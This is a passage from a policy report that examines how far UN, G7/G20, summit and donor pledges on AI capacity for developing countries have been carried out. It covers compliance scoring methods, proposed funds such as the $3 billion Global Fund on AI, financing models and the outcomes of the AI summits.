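| By when? | No date | The session that ended in September 2025 |
| Who checks? | Nobody | The UN itself |
| What follows a failure? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

The tracker's only milestone for the objective is that the Secretary-General submits his report on financing options, the same report that proposed five tiers of AI maturity. The deadline was 25 September 2025, and the milestone is marked "Completed". This is correct, since Guterres had issued the report in July.

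The status proves that the report exists and that Guterres delivered it on time. The report only offers options for governments to consider, and the status doesn't show whether the General Assembly chose any of them, whether anyone invested more, how much money has arrived, or whether any country gained capacity. More than a year after its delivery, Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, still described the Global Fund on AI as "proposed".

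The UN states openly what the milestone measures, but a reader who sees "Completed" next to an objective about investment could easily think that investment has grown. A milestone for the first part of the objective would need a sum, a date and a list of countries that had received the money.

### Other AI milestones on the tracker

The UN's *Objective 5.7* is to help developing countries build AI skills and get access to computing power. Five of its nine milestones are complete. These are two reports and three conferences. One of the reports is the financing report again, so anyone adding up the completed milestones would count it twice.

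The most useful of the nine milestones is a plan to train 10,000 people by the end of 2025, because it at least has a number and a date. It is listed as "In progress". But it doesn't specify how long the training lasts or what people should be able to do afterwards, and it requires only "a focus on developing countries". The UN could mark it as complete even if 10,000 people, many of them in rich countries, had only watched a one-hour video. To measure an outcome, the UN could ask a year later how many of the trainees were working on AI in government and what they had done.

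Another milestone, an online platform with a toolbox for capacity-building, was due in December 2025 and is also marked "In progress". The platform may be useful, but its launch alone wouldn't show that people use it.

Milestones for the Compact as a whole follow the same pattern. The UN completed *Follow-up and review action 9* by publishing a map of who is doing what to carry out the Compact. It completed the first part of *Follow-up and review action 7* by setting up a working group to coordinate UN agencies, but that coordination has no deadline.

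The tracker has two broader limits. First, the UN (2025) last updated it on 25 September 2025, so its entries may not reflect later progress. For example, the 2026 AI for Good summit is listed as "Not started", although it took place in July 2026.

The other limit is that the tracker mostly leaves out governments, because the UN monitors only the work it is responsible for. According to the UN's *About the Pact*, member states are responsible for 261 of the 363 commitments in the Pact and its annexes. The UN publicly tracks ten items from the Compact, two of which concern AI, but member states and other outside groups lead about 80 percent of the Compact's commitments, according to the UN's *GDC Implementation Map* (2025). If a rich country has done nothing to help poorer ones with AI, the tracker won't show it.

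### How researchers score the G7 and G20

Outside researchers check some governments' pledges. Since 1996 the G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has scored how well G7 members keep their summit promises. A sister group scores G20 members, which include large developing countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia.

The method is in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). Researchers first decide which sentences in a summit text are commitments. A commitment has to be a collective promise about the future, precise enough to measure, and worded so that it binds the leaders politically. "We pledge" usually qualifies, while "we welcome" does not. The researchers then choose some of the commitments and give each member one of three scores:

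- +1 for full compliance
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress
- −1 for no compliance, or for acting against the commitment

They average the members' scores to get a number, *c*, between −1 and +1, then convert it to a percentage with the formula (*c* + 1)/2, so −1 becomes 0 percent, 0 becomes 50 percent and +1 becomes 100 percent.

In June 2025, for example, the G7 leaders promised to "work with emerging market and developing country partners to close digital divides". A year later, the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave seven of the eight members (the EU counts as one) a score of +1 and Germany a 0. The average score is 0.875. Adding 1 and halving gives 0.9375, or about 94 percent.

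The 94 percent score means that seven members did enough to earn full marks and one did about half, not that the G7 closed 94 percent of the digital divide. An average also doesn't show which members failed. If Germany had refused to act and received −1, the score would still have been 88 percent. A G7 pledge on frontier AI could score 88 percent even if the United States, where most of the G7's frontier developers are based, did nothing.

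| Pledges scored | Number of commitments | Average | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 2025: digital divides | 1 | +0.88 | 94% |
| G7 2025: AI for smaller businesses | 1 | +0.75 | 88% |
| G7 2025: AI in energy systems | 1 | +0.75 | 88% |
| G7 2025: all subjects | 20 | +0.61 | 80% |
| G7 2024: all subjects | 20 | +0.83 | 92% |
| G20 2024: all subjects | 13 | +0.40 | 70% |

The G20 figure comes from the G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* and covers only about six months of action, compared with nearly a year for the G7. G7 scores on digital subjects tend to rise as the year goes on. According to *G7 France*, a volume on the 2026 summit, six digital commitments from 2025 averaged 83 percent by December 2025. By June 2026 the six scores averaged about 91 percent.

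Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports average compliance of 92 percent with AI commitments since 2018 and concludes that G7 governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. The average is based on only four scores, which is weak evidence for that conclusion, since Kirton counts 127 G7 commitments on AI, including some on quantum technology. One of the two commitments that scored 100 percent was a promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", which would be hard to break. The lowest score, 75 percent, was for a promise to retrain workers.

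### What the scores leave out

Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen scored only 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 summit, and the sample was not random. Researchers choose commitments mainly by importance, but under the manual they may also consider whether information is easy to find and whether members can comply within a year. Both criteria may favour commitments that governments are likely to keep.

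The scores also measure activity much more than results. For the 2024 version of the pledge on digital divides, the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) defines "closing" as "to reduce to nil". By that definition every G7 member failed, since billions of people still have poor internet access or none. But the scoring guide gives full marks for at least four "strong actions", such as paying for broadband or launching a digital literacy programme, and seven of the eight members got full marks.

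Analysts don't always follow their own rules. The 2024 guide says that "domestic action does not count for full or partial compliance", but most of the evidence for Canada's +1 is domestic, including CAD 271.9 million for fast internet in four Inuit communities. The digital projects abroad are much smaller, with CAD 3.16 million for women entrepreneurs in the Caribbean and CAD 12 million for vocational training in Asia that includes digital skills. France also received +1, partly for eleven video tutorials on tasks such as applying for French housing assistance. Both countries did some relevant work abroad, but it is hard to see from the evidence listed why either received full marks.

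The 2025 scores have a similar problem. According to van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, the first item of evidence for Canada's +1 on training people for quantum technology is a project to help women with episodic disabilities at work. The description does not mention quantum technology.

A high score doesn't show that the summit made a difference either. The manual requires deliberate new effort but not proof that the pledge caused it, so a government can get credit for a broadband programme it had already planned. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would have to estimate what the government would have done without it, which is much harder.

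Missing evidence can lower a member's score. If analysts search thoroughly and find nothing, the member gets −1, so a member whose ministry does the work but rarely updates its website can score the same as one that does nothing. Developing countries in the G20 tend to publish less than rich ones, so this probably hurts them more.

Even so, the groups publish their evidence and invite corrections, so readers can find these problems themselves. They also give low scores, such as −0.38, or 31 percent, for the G7's 2025 promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets. The individual scores and the evidence behind them are more useful than the averages.

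### When governments assess themselves

Many checks on AI policy rely on self-assessment. The best-known example for developing countries is UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, published in 2023 to help governments apply the agency's recommendation on AI ethics. The long questionnaire covers a country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and infrastructure. A national team gathers the answers with help from UNESCO and local experts, and the resulting report recommends next steps for the government.

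This kind of assessment works well for diagnosing problems. A ministry may learn that it has no reliable figures on internet access in rural schools, or that three departments are drafting separate AI policies. But the assessment is weak evidence that a government has kept a promise. The government decides whether to take part, supplies many of the answers and has a large say in whom the team consults. It can truthfully report that the country has a data protection law even if the regulator has two employees and has never opened a case. Showing progress also requires a second assessment with the same questions.

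Governments would probably answer less honestly if the results were used to allocate funding or assign blame. A government that wants investors might exaggerate its readiness, while one that wants aid might understate it.

Other parts of the system have the same weakness of relying on self-reporting. One speaker at a UN meeting on the Pact encouraged governments to report on it through voluntary national reviews, which governments write themselves. According to the South Centre, the frontier AI companies that made commitments in New Delhi are supposed to report their own progress through a voluntary framework linked to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

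Schoemaker, who works on digital technology at the UN University's policy research centre, suggests peer review instead. His examples are the Universal Periodic Review of human rights, the International Monetary Fund's regular reviews of national economies, and the reporting mechanism of the Open Government Partnership. He says that such reviews have changed how states behave without any binding authority. Only the human rights review is done by peers, since the Fund uses its own staff and the Partnership uses independent reviewers, but in all three someone outside the government does the reviewing. For AI, Ghana and Kenya could review each other's progress, though both would need to spare officials to do it.

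### The 2027 review and the dispute over its scope

The next major review of the Compact's promises will be a high-level meeting during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Governments will have a progress report from the Secretary-General and contributions from companies, researchers and civil society. The UN's milestone for *Follow-up and review action 13* was only to begin collecting data for the report by June 2026.

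Before the meeting, the President of the General Assembly has to appoint two or more diplomats, called co-facilitators, to lead talks on how the review will work. Schoemaker thinks these talks could matter more than the meeting, because they may settle what the review covers.

A narrow review would cover only what has happened to each paragraph of the Compact. Schoemaker expects the result to be "accurate, uncontested and irrelevant". He wants a wide review that would also assess arrangements outside the UN, such as the OECD principles, the G7's code for AI developers, the Evaluation Network and the new cooperation organisation in Shanghai. This would give countries outside these groups a rare chance to comment on arrangements that affect them.

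The case for a narrow review is stronger than he allows. The UN has no authority over the OECD or the G7, and their members could decline to provide information. A meeting that tried to assess every arrangement might have no time to ask whether governments had kept the promises they made in 2024. Since the public tracker mostly leaves governments out, a paragraph-by-paragraph check of what each government has done would be new, and some governments would find it uncomfortable.

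The progress report would be more useful if it included what each government had spent and what the recipients said they had received. If it draws mainly on the UN's own milestones, it will list reports, conferences and working groups, and the UN will largely be assessing itself. A review of the whole Pact, involving heads of state and government, will follow in 2028.

### The case for vague pledges

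Diplomats have good reasons to accept vague promises, which far more countries will sign and which can lead to firmer ones later. A government that isn't sure what it can afford may agree to a general aim, and its officials can then use the text to argue for a budget.

There is decent evidence that vague texts attract signatures. By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi Declaration, whose language the South Centre calls aspirational. UN members adopted the Compact by consensus. The Council of Europe's binding convention on AI has far fewer signatories, though it is also harder to join.

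Some vague promises have also become specific. The UN Panel and the UN Dialogue began as promises in the Compact, and the General Assembly settled the details within a year. IISD, a Canadian research institute, reports that Guterres listed the launch of the Panel as progress under the Pact. This is fair, though a new panel is an output rather than an outcome.

Binding rules have followed weaker commitments in other cases too. The 1985 ozone convention set no limits on any chemical, but the Montreal Protocol did two years later. In 2024 AI companies promised in Seoul to publish their plans for managing severe risks, and in 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish such plans. It is hard to say how much the earlier commitments contributed, because scientists discovered the ozone hole between the two ozone agreements and California's legislators had their own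 reasons to act.

People also tend to remember the promises that became firm commitments and forget the rest. G7 leaders (then the G8) first promised to tackle the digital divide at Okinawa in 2000, as Rudolph and MacKellar recount. They set up a task force, and at the next summit they gave it work on training teachers. The 2025 pledge still had no amount or deadline, and it left out the gender gap, which the 2024 version had included.

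The UN Panel was cheap, and the General Assembly could create it with a vote. Closing the digital divide requires governments to spend large sums from their own budgets over many years. A few cases suggest, but can't prove, that vague promises to create a body become firm commitments more easily than vague promises to pay. A developing country asked to sign a vague promise of money should probably hold out for at least an amount and a date.

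## Money promised for AI capacity and money paid

A promise with an amount and a date can still fail, because the money has to pass through several hands before it helps anyone. Headline figures for AI capacity can refer to any of five stages:

1. Announcement: a government, company or foundation names a sum in public.
2. Signed commitment: the donor signs an agreement on how much it will pay and when.
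3. Payment: the donor transfers money to a fund or agency.
4. Disbursement: the fund or agency passes money to the ministry, university or firm that will do the work.
5. Result: the work changes something, such as a ministry's ability to test an AI tool.

Suppose a donor country announces $10 million for AI testers in Malawi. The donor's parliament approves $8 million, and the donor signs an agreement to pay that amount into a fund over four years. A year later, the donor has paid in $2 million, the fund has sent $1.5 million to Malawi, and two testers have started work. The donor can still truthfully say that it announced $10 million, although only 15% of that has reached Malawi.

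A target is only an amount that somebody hopes others will give, so it comes before all five stages. The best-known sum in this field, $3 billion for the Global Fund on AI, is a target.

### How the Global Fund on AI reached $3 billion

The UN's advisory body on AI proposed the fund in September 2024, in the same report that counted 118 countries outside the main initiatives. The fund was meant "to put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have a minimum AI capacity. The advisers argued that no existing fund had the size and mandate to do this. The UN's own pooled funds had little expertise in AI, struggled to raise money from companies and did not always pay organisations outside the UN system.

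When governments adopted the Global Digital Compact that month, they asked Guterres for financing options instead of creating the fund. He delivered them in July 2025 in United Nations report A/79/966. He suggested an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, which could bring a group of the least prepared countries up to the minimum in two to four years. The report does not break this range down by country or type of spending.

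The fund would collect voluntary contributions, mainly from governments and philanthropic foundations. Independent technical panels would assess proposals. The fund would be temporary, with benchmarks and a plan to close once it had met its goals.

Guterres wanted contributions and decisions to be public, along with a yearly report on results. But he proposed reporting the fund's spending only "in the aggregate", as one overall figure. An outsider could not tell from that figure alone how much had reached any one country.

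At the launch of the UN Dialogue in September 2025, Guterres described three pillars of the UN's work on AI: policy, science and capacity. Within a year the UN Dialogue was meeting on policy and the UN Panel was reporting on science, but there was still no fund for capacity.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, the top of his earlier range (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). He said this was less than 1 percent of the annual revenue of a single technology company. That is true of companies with revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon and Alphabet, but the comparison shows only what they could afford.

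He had more success with his call for a global network of centres that would exchange knowledge on AI capacity. He said member states had responded to it. Joining a network costs a government much less than contributing to a fund, because it can offer a centre that it already pays for.

Supporters kept asking for the fund through 2026. In May, the Indian research centre CCG and the Global Network Initiative urged the UN Dialogue to take the proposal forward (CCG and GNI, 2026). At the Dialogue, the South Centre asked for the fund to be established. CADE, in its account of the co-chairs' summary, mentions calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, but no contribution to the fund.

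At the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, participants issued a call to action urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity. As Xinhua describes it, the call gives no amount or date. allAfrica's report on the summit still refers to the fund as one that Guterres "has proposed".

No donor appears to have promised the fund any money by then. More than two years after the advisory body proposed the fund, it had not reached even the first of the five stages, and Guterres's successor may have other priorities.

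The United States looks unlikely to contribute. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Kratsios told the Security Council in September that talks between countries about AI must not turn into "global governance". A fund for training and computing power would be a new UN-backed institution for AI, even though it would govern very little.

### What $3 billion would buy

If the fund raised $3 billion and shared it equally among 50 countries over four years, each would get $15 million a year. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

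| Fund | Years | Countries | Per country per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 4 | 50 | $15 million |
| $3 billion | 2 | 50 | $30 million |
| $3 billion | 4 | 92 | about $8 million |
| $1 billion | 4 | 50 | $5 million |

The third row covers every country in the UN's three groups of vulnerable states. All four rows ignore the fund's running costs.

Fifteen million dollars a year is a lot for testing and regulation but modest for computing. India's initial public funding for AI safety was about $2 million. Dias cites a price of $64,000 a month to rent Google's most powerful chips, which is $768,000 a year. At that price, the whole $15 million would pay for fewer than 20 such rentals and leave nothing for salaries, data or electricity.

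Equal shares would also be worth very different amounts per person, about $1,500 a year in Tuvalu and less than 15 cents a year in Ethiopia.

### The levy that companies could choose to pay

One of Guterres's ideas for raising the money is a voluntary levy. A group of large technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of "relevant technology transactions". Dividing $3 billion by each rate gives the value of transactions the levy would need:

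- at 0.01 percent, $3 billion ÷ 0.0001 = $30 trillion
- at 0.05 percent, $3 billion ÷ 0.0005 = $6 trillion

Over four years, that means $1.5 trillion in transactions a year at the higher rate, or $7.5 trillion at the lower rate. Online retail sales worldwide are very roughly $6 trillion a year. Platforms that handle a quarter of those sales would have to join and stay for four years at the higher rate, and even all online retail sales would not be enough at the lower rate. Payments between businesses or advertising sales might also count, but the UN report does not define which transactions are relevant.

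The precedent Guterres cites is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. That is about $130 million a year, and raising $3 billion at that rate would take about 23 years. The charge is also required by law in countries such as France, so airlines there cannot opt out when profits fall. But a technology platform could leave a voluntary scheme at any time, which would make it hard for the fund to promise a country four years of support.

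### A smaller UN fund that has received money

The UN already has a Digital Cooperation Fund, which is separate from the Global Fund on AI. Its donors had committed $8.6 million in total by March 2026, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). Besides AI governance, the fund covers data governance, open-source software, cooperation on the Global Digital Compact, and digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments.

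The comparison with the Global Fund on AI therefore shows only a difference in scale. The $3 billion target is about 350 times what donors have committed to the smaller fund since its launch in 2023.

Nine governments and three philanthropic organisations made those commitments, which range from about $20,000 to $2 million. The nine are the governments of the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the commitments date from 2023 and 2024, before the General Assembly created the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue.

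The fund has at least started paying for work. Its AI project helped keep experts and officials engaged while governments negotiated the resolution that set up the Panel and the Dialogue. That is useful diplomacy, but it does not buy chips or train testers. The fund is also trying to raise money for people from developing countries to attend the Dialogue.

Another project produced a second version of a set of safeguards for digital public infrastructure, with more than 250 recommended practices. Nine countries are implementing the safeguards and 16 more have asked for help. Elsewhere, the same annual report refers to "25 governments now building against the Framework", which counts the 16 requests as work already under way. For 2026 the project was seeking $4 million, nearly half the total that donors had committed to the fund.

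### The $60 billion fund for Africa

The largest promise came from the Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali in April 2025, where participants resolved to establish a $60 billion fund for AI across the continent. The fund would be 20 times the size of the proposed Global Fund on AI and would average about $1.1 billion for each of Africa's 54 countries.

The summit's declaration said that the money would come from public, private and philanthropic sources, but it committed no particular government, bank or foundation to pay. Three months later the United Nations warned that many recent funding announcements were still preliminary, and that several did not clearly identify where the money would come from. Just before this warning, it had used the Kigali fund as a leading example, though the warning itself did not name the fund.

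In September 2025 the South Centre (2025) referred to an "AI for Africa Fund" as one of the new financing mechanisms being explored. This may be the Kigali fund under another name or a separate idea. No donor appears to have announced a contribution to the Kigali fund since then. Private talks could be further along, but there is no public evidence of progress beyond the fund's announcement.

Political leaders have shown interest in AI, but the first fund has not begun to pay out, which adds to the reasons for proposing another. AI was a central topic when African leaders met in Nairobi in May 2026 (Ndege, 2026, *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure*). In November, Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed a new $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund*).

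### How far other promises had got

Some smaller efforts had moved further. Enza Capital, an investment firm in Nairobi, reached a first close on its AI fund in November 2026, with about $21 million of a $60 million target, according to *Enza Capital Reaches $21m First Close for AI Africa Fund* (Whitehead, 2026). At a first close, the first group of investors has signed binding commitments and the manager can start to invest, but the investors usually pay in instalments when the manager asks for the money.

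Whitehead (2026) reported in *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna* that African AI firms signed seven partnerships with Italian and other European companies in June 2026, under an AI hub that the G7 had endorsed. A partnership can involve shared software or access to customers, so not all seven necessarily involved a payment.

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme also have a joint scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which they were moving from launch into delivery in October 2026, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery* (Whitehead, 2026). Delivery can begin with hiring staff, long before a bank lends anything. Morocco is at an earlier stage, with a planned $256 million fund for start-ups (Whitehead, 2026, *Morocco Plans $256m Fund for AI Startups*).

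Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, announced $400 million in initial commitments from the French government, philanthropies and companies. Its goal was $2.5 billion over five years. The foundation supports public-interest AI in both rich and poor countries, so the $400 million is not reserved for developing countries. It is unclear how much of the money donors have paid and how much the foundation has granted.

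| Promise | Sum | Furthest stage shown | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI fund (Kigali) | $60 billion | Announcement | September 2025 |
| Adesina's Africa fund | $10 billion | Proposal | November 2026 |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $10 billion | Launch, with delivery starting | October 2026 |
| Global Fund on AI | $3 billion | Target | November 2026 |
| Current AI | $400 million | Announced commitments | February 2025 |
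| Moroccan start-up fund | $256 million | Announcement | November 2026 |
| Enza Capital's AI fund | $21 million | Signed commitments | November 2026 |
| Digital Cooperation Fund | $8.6 million | Disbursement and some outputs | April 2026 |

Only the two smallest sums had clearly passed the announcement stage, partly because small sums are easier to raise. The column adds up to more than $80 billion, but a ministry could spend almost none of it.

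### Countries that the announcements miss

Most of these schemes serve one country or one region. In mid-2025, the United Nations reviewed funding announcements and found that 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might not be covered by any of them, even if the Kigali fund reached every African country. These 48 states include ten least developed countries and make up more than half of the 92 states in the UN's three vulnerable groups.

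Countries that might not be covered could still get some money. A development bank can lend to Nepal or Haiti for a project that includes AI, even if no special fund names them. The review is also more than a year old, but it shows why totals can mislead. The UN listed a European Union plan for €200 billion of investment in AI among the large announcements beside the Kigali fund, and that plan is mainly for Europe's own industry.

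More funds could also mean more work for the countries they are supposed to help. Each donor has its own forms, visits and reports, and the same few officials in a small ministry may have to handle them all. Guterres proposed a platform where funders would share plans, agree on common measures of progress and look for gaps. The platform would not distribute money itself, so it could be useful even if the Global Fund on AI never opens. Donors could also start it at a much lower cost than the fund.

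### Paying for results, as the AIDS fund does

Guterres's main model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 and worked in over 100 countries. A national committee designs a programme and applies for a grant, and independent specialists review the application. The fund then pays in stages, and later payments depend on whether the country has met agreed targets and used the earlier money properly. An inspector general can investigate fraud.

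The committees, specialists and inspectors would transfer well to AI, but the targets would be harder to adapt. A clinic can count the patients who receive HIV treatment, and doctors have strong evidence that the treatment saves lives. The obvious targets for AI are the number of trainees or chips, or the publication of a national strategy. A ministry can meet all of these and still be unable to tell whether a triage tool misses sick children.

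According to the UN report, more than 87 percent of graduates of a German training programme for officials "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". A national strategy depends on ministers, budgets and many other officials, so one graduate can hardly have implemented it alone, and some graduates may have counted the same strategy. A fund that paid for results like these could pay several times for one strategy.

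A better target for the health ministry in the earlier example would be to complete a local trial and publish the number of urgent cases the tool missed. The fund could pay for the trial whether the tool passed or failed, so the ministry would have no reason to hide a bad result.

Performance payments can also hurt the countries that most need help. A ministry with two specialists may miss a target because one resigns, and then lose the money to hire a replacement. Guterres seems to have seen this problem, because he also recommended ordinary grants for the least prepared countries, which need predictable money. It makes sense to combine fixed grants for salaries and basic records with payments by result for specific projects.

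### Borrowing against future aid

The other main model is the vaccine bond. It helps when donors can promise money over many years but a programme needs it now:

1. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years.
2. The World Bank, as treasury manager, uses the pledges to back bonds, which investors buy.
3. The proceeds go straight to Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries.
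4. The donors' later payments repay the investors, with interest.

The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. They bring money forward but do not create more of it. Suppose donors pledge $100 million at the end of each year for ten years, and investors want 4 percent interest. The bonds would raise

$100 million × (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.04 ≈ $811 million.

The programme gets $811 million at once in place of $1 billion over ten years, before fees.

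For vaccines this is often a good exchange, because a child who gets a vaccine today may be protected for life, and fewer infections now mean fewer later. Guterres thinks AI bonds would suit data centres, which are expensive to build and bring long-term benefits. He is right about the building and its electricity supply, which can last for decades. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, so donors could still be paying in 2040 for chips that a country stopped using in 2032.

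Bonds could work better for power lines, school connections and digitising public records. Issuing them also requires binding pledges to borrow against, which the Global Fund on AI does not have.

Guterres also suggests debt swaps, in which a creditor cancels part of a country's debt and the country spends an equivalent amount on AI capacity. A swap frees money only if the country would otherwise have repaid that debt. A country that would have defaulted gains no cash and takes on a new spending obligation.

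### What donors may count as money paid

Disputes over how to count promised money can last for years, as they have in climate finance. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. By the OECD's count, they first reached that level in 2022, two years late, with about $116 billion. Oxfam estimated the real value of that year's support at no more than $35 billion. Much of the difference came from loans, which donors counted at full value although the recipients had to repay them.

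Recipient countries had disputed climate finance totals years earlier. The OECD estimated the 2014 total at about $62 billion, and India's finance ministry replied that the only firm figure it could find was $2.2 billion in payments from dedicated climate funds. Both figures were defensible because the original pledge did not specify whether loans, private investment or relabelled aid would count.

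Valuing gifts in kind is another complication with AI. Guterres wants companies to offer services such as cloud computing at cost or below market rates, in exchange for access to new markets and skilled people. A company could give a university computing credits with a list price of $10 million that cost much less to provide. If half the credits expire unused, the company may still report $10 million.

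Donors and recipients could avoid some of this by agreeing on rules before the first contribution. They could list grants, loans and private investment separately, and count only the credits that people used.

### Private investment and open models

Some people doubt that a fund matters very much, because companies want customers in developing countries and private investors have far more money than aid agencies. A start-up can also adapt an open-weight model for free instead of paying to train one from scratch. Guterres partly agrees and recommends that countries with little money adapt existing models rather than build their own.

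Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit by video that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. Microsoft would profit from this, but that doesn't invalidate his argument. Whitehead (2026) makes a similar argument about Africa in *Africa’s AI Challenge Is No Longer Awareness. It Is Investability*, saying that the continent no longer needs convincing that AI matters and now has to attract investors. On this view, reliable electricity and clear rules may do more than grants.

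According to the United Nations, the least prepared countries usually cannot attract enough private investment because the likely returns are too low for the risk. Even schemes that use public money to reduce investors' risk would probably work only after a country had reached the minimum capacity. Nairobi already has an AI investment fund, but investors have much less reason to start one in Tuvalu.

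Two civil society coalitions say that even open models often rely on a few companies' systems for hosting and distribution, Third World Network reports. The coalitions want a "global facility for public compute", with a network of research centres that people in developing countries could use. Participants in Bridgetown similarly proposed regional pools of AI chips, funded jointly by governments, businesses and philanthropies. Several countries can keep a shared pool busy more easily than one small country can, which lowers the cost of each test.

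The South Centre supports open models because they help countries avoid dependence on one supplier, but it argues that access counts as inclusion only if people can use what they get. An open model might remove the licence fee for the health ministry, but the ministry would still need doctors for the trial, a lawyer and a regulator.

Private investment and open models will probably do more than a fund to spread the use of AI, especially while the fund has no money. But neither is likely to bring money for independent testing or regulation. Investors earn nothing from a regulator and may lose money if it suspends their product.

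A fund limited to these neglected jobs could be much smaller. Giving 50 countries $2 million a year each for testers, lawyers and regulators would cost $400 million over four years, less than a seventh of the current target.

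## What AI summits and companies pledged, and what followed

Regulators also need promises they can hold someone to. Most of the international promises about safe AI come from the four AI summits and the companies that attended them. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), the series still relies on informal rules, an ad hoc secretariat and whatever agenda the host prefers. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, add that nobody tracks progress on promises from one summit to the next. An outsider therefore has to compare the texts and look for results one promise at a time.

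| Summit | Countries behind the main text | Mentions of AI safety | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | 15 | Russia |
| Seoul, 2024 (leaders) | 10 | 14 | China, India, Brazil, South Africa |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | 6 | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | 0 | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye |

The counts of safety mentions come from Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection by the research centre Carnegie India. The EU also endorsed all four texts. Some countries that are not listed as endorsing a text may not have attended the summit, rather than refused to sign. The United States and Britain gave the clearest refusals, in Paris.

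### Bletchley, November 2023

Ten of the 28 countries at Bletchley were developing ones, including China and India. The governments agreed that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They also welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity. Their declaration set no tasks or deadlines for any government on accountability or inclusion.

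Two side agreements were more specific. In one, ten governments and several leading companies agreed that states should help test the next generation of models before release. No developing country took part. The agreement led the British and American institutes to jointly test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024.

The other was an £80 million programme on AI for development, which Britain announced with Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners. Its aims for the five years to 2028 included some that outsiders could check, such as at least eight AI research labs at African universities and help with regulation for at least ten countries. It also aimed to make at least five African countries influential in the worldwide conversation about AI. This is hard to measure, but it is one of the few summit promises that concern influence as well as access.

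### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul declaration has "inclusive" in its title, but none of the leaders who adopted it represented a developing country. They also backed the network of safety institutes that became the Evaluation Network.

The ministers' statement had more signatories and set them a harder task. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work together to identify the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose severe risks. Nine of the 27 were developing countries. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. France gathered governments and companies again in November 2026, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that they had still not agreed on any shared risk limits.

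Forming the network required less of governments than agreeing on a shared threshold. The ten governments only had to connect institutes that most of them were already building. A shared threshold would have required a government to say in advance when a company in its own country should stop.

### Paris, February 2025

The Paris statement made access to AI for countries that lack it one of its priorities. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* compares the four texts and finds that the Paris statement was the first to recognise the need for wider access to reduce digital divides. Bletchley's signatories had already mentioned the digital divide, so the change was mainly in emphasis. The African Union Commission also endorsed the Paris statement. Its endorsement gave Africa a collective presence but did not commit any of the union's members.

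Britain said it refused because the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little about national security, whereas the American vice president, JD Vance, warned in his speech that heavy European regulation could hold back innovation.

The Paris summit mainly produced the Current AI foundation and a coalition on AI's environmental effects. The coalition had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and 11 governments, according to Research ICT Africa. India, Kenya and Morocco were the only developing countries among the 11. The safety plans that companies had promised in Seoul were also due by the Paris summit, but the governments' statement did not list the companies that had missed the deadline.

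### What India put on the agenda

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first held in a developing country. India organised it around seven working groups on skills, inclusion, trusted AI, energy and resilience, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Earlier hosts had mostly focused on how to build and govern the most capable models safely, while India focused on how existing AI could reach farmers, clinics and schools, and on who controls the computing power and data it depends on.

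It was also by far the largest of the four. Singh and colleagues report about 600,000 visitors, delegations from more than 100 countries, 22 heads of state or government, and more than $200 billion in investment announced there.

The Indian government set one of the firmest targets when it planned to expand its own public computing capacity to 100,000 AI chips by the end of 2026. Anyone with access to the records will soon be able to check whether it met the target, because the number, the deadline and the government responsible are all clear. Other developing countries have not been promised a share of those chips.

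### Did 88 countries sign, or more than 90?

The list includes 90 countries. Published figures differ because the list grew after the summit and many reports counted two international organisations as countries.

- On 21 February the Indian government announced 88 endorsements. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying that these were 86 countries and two organisations.
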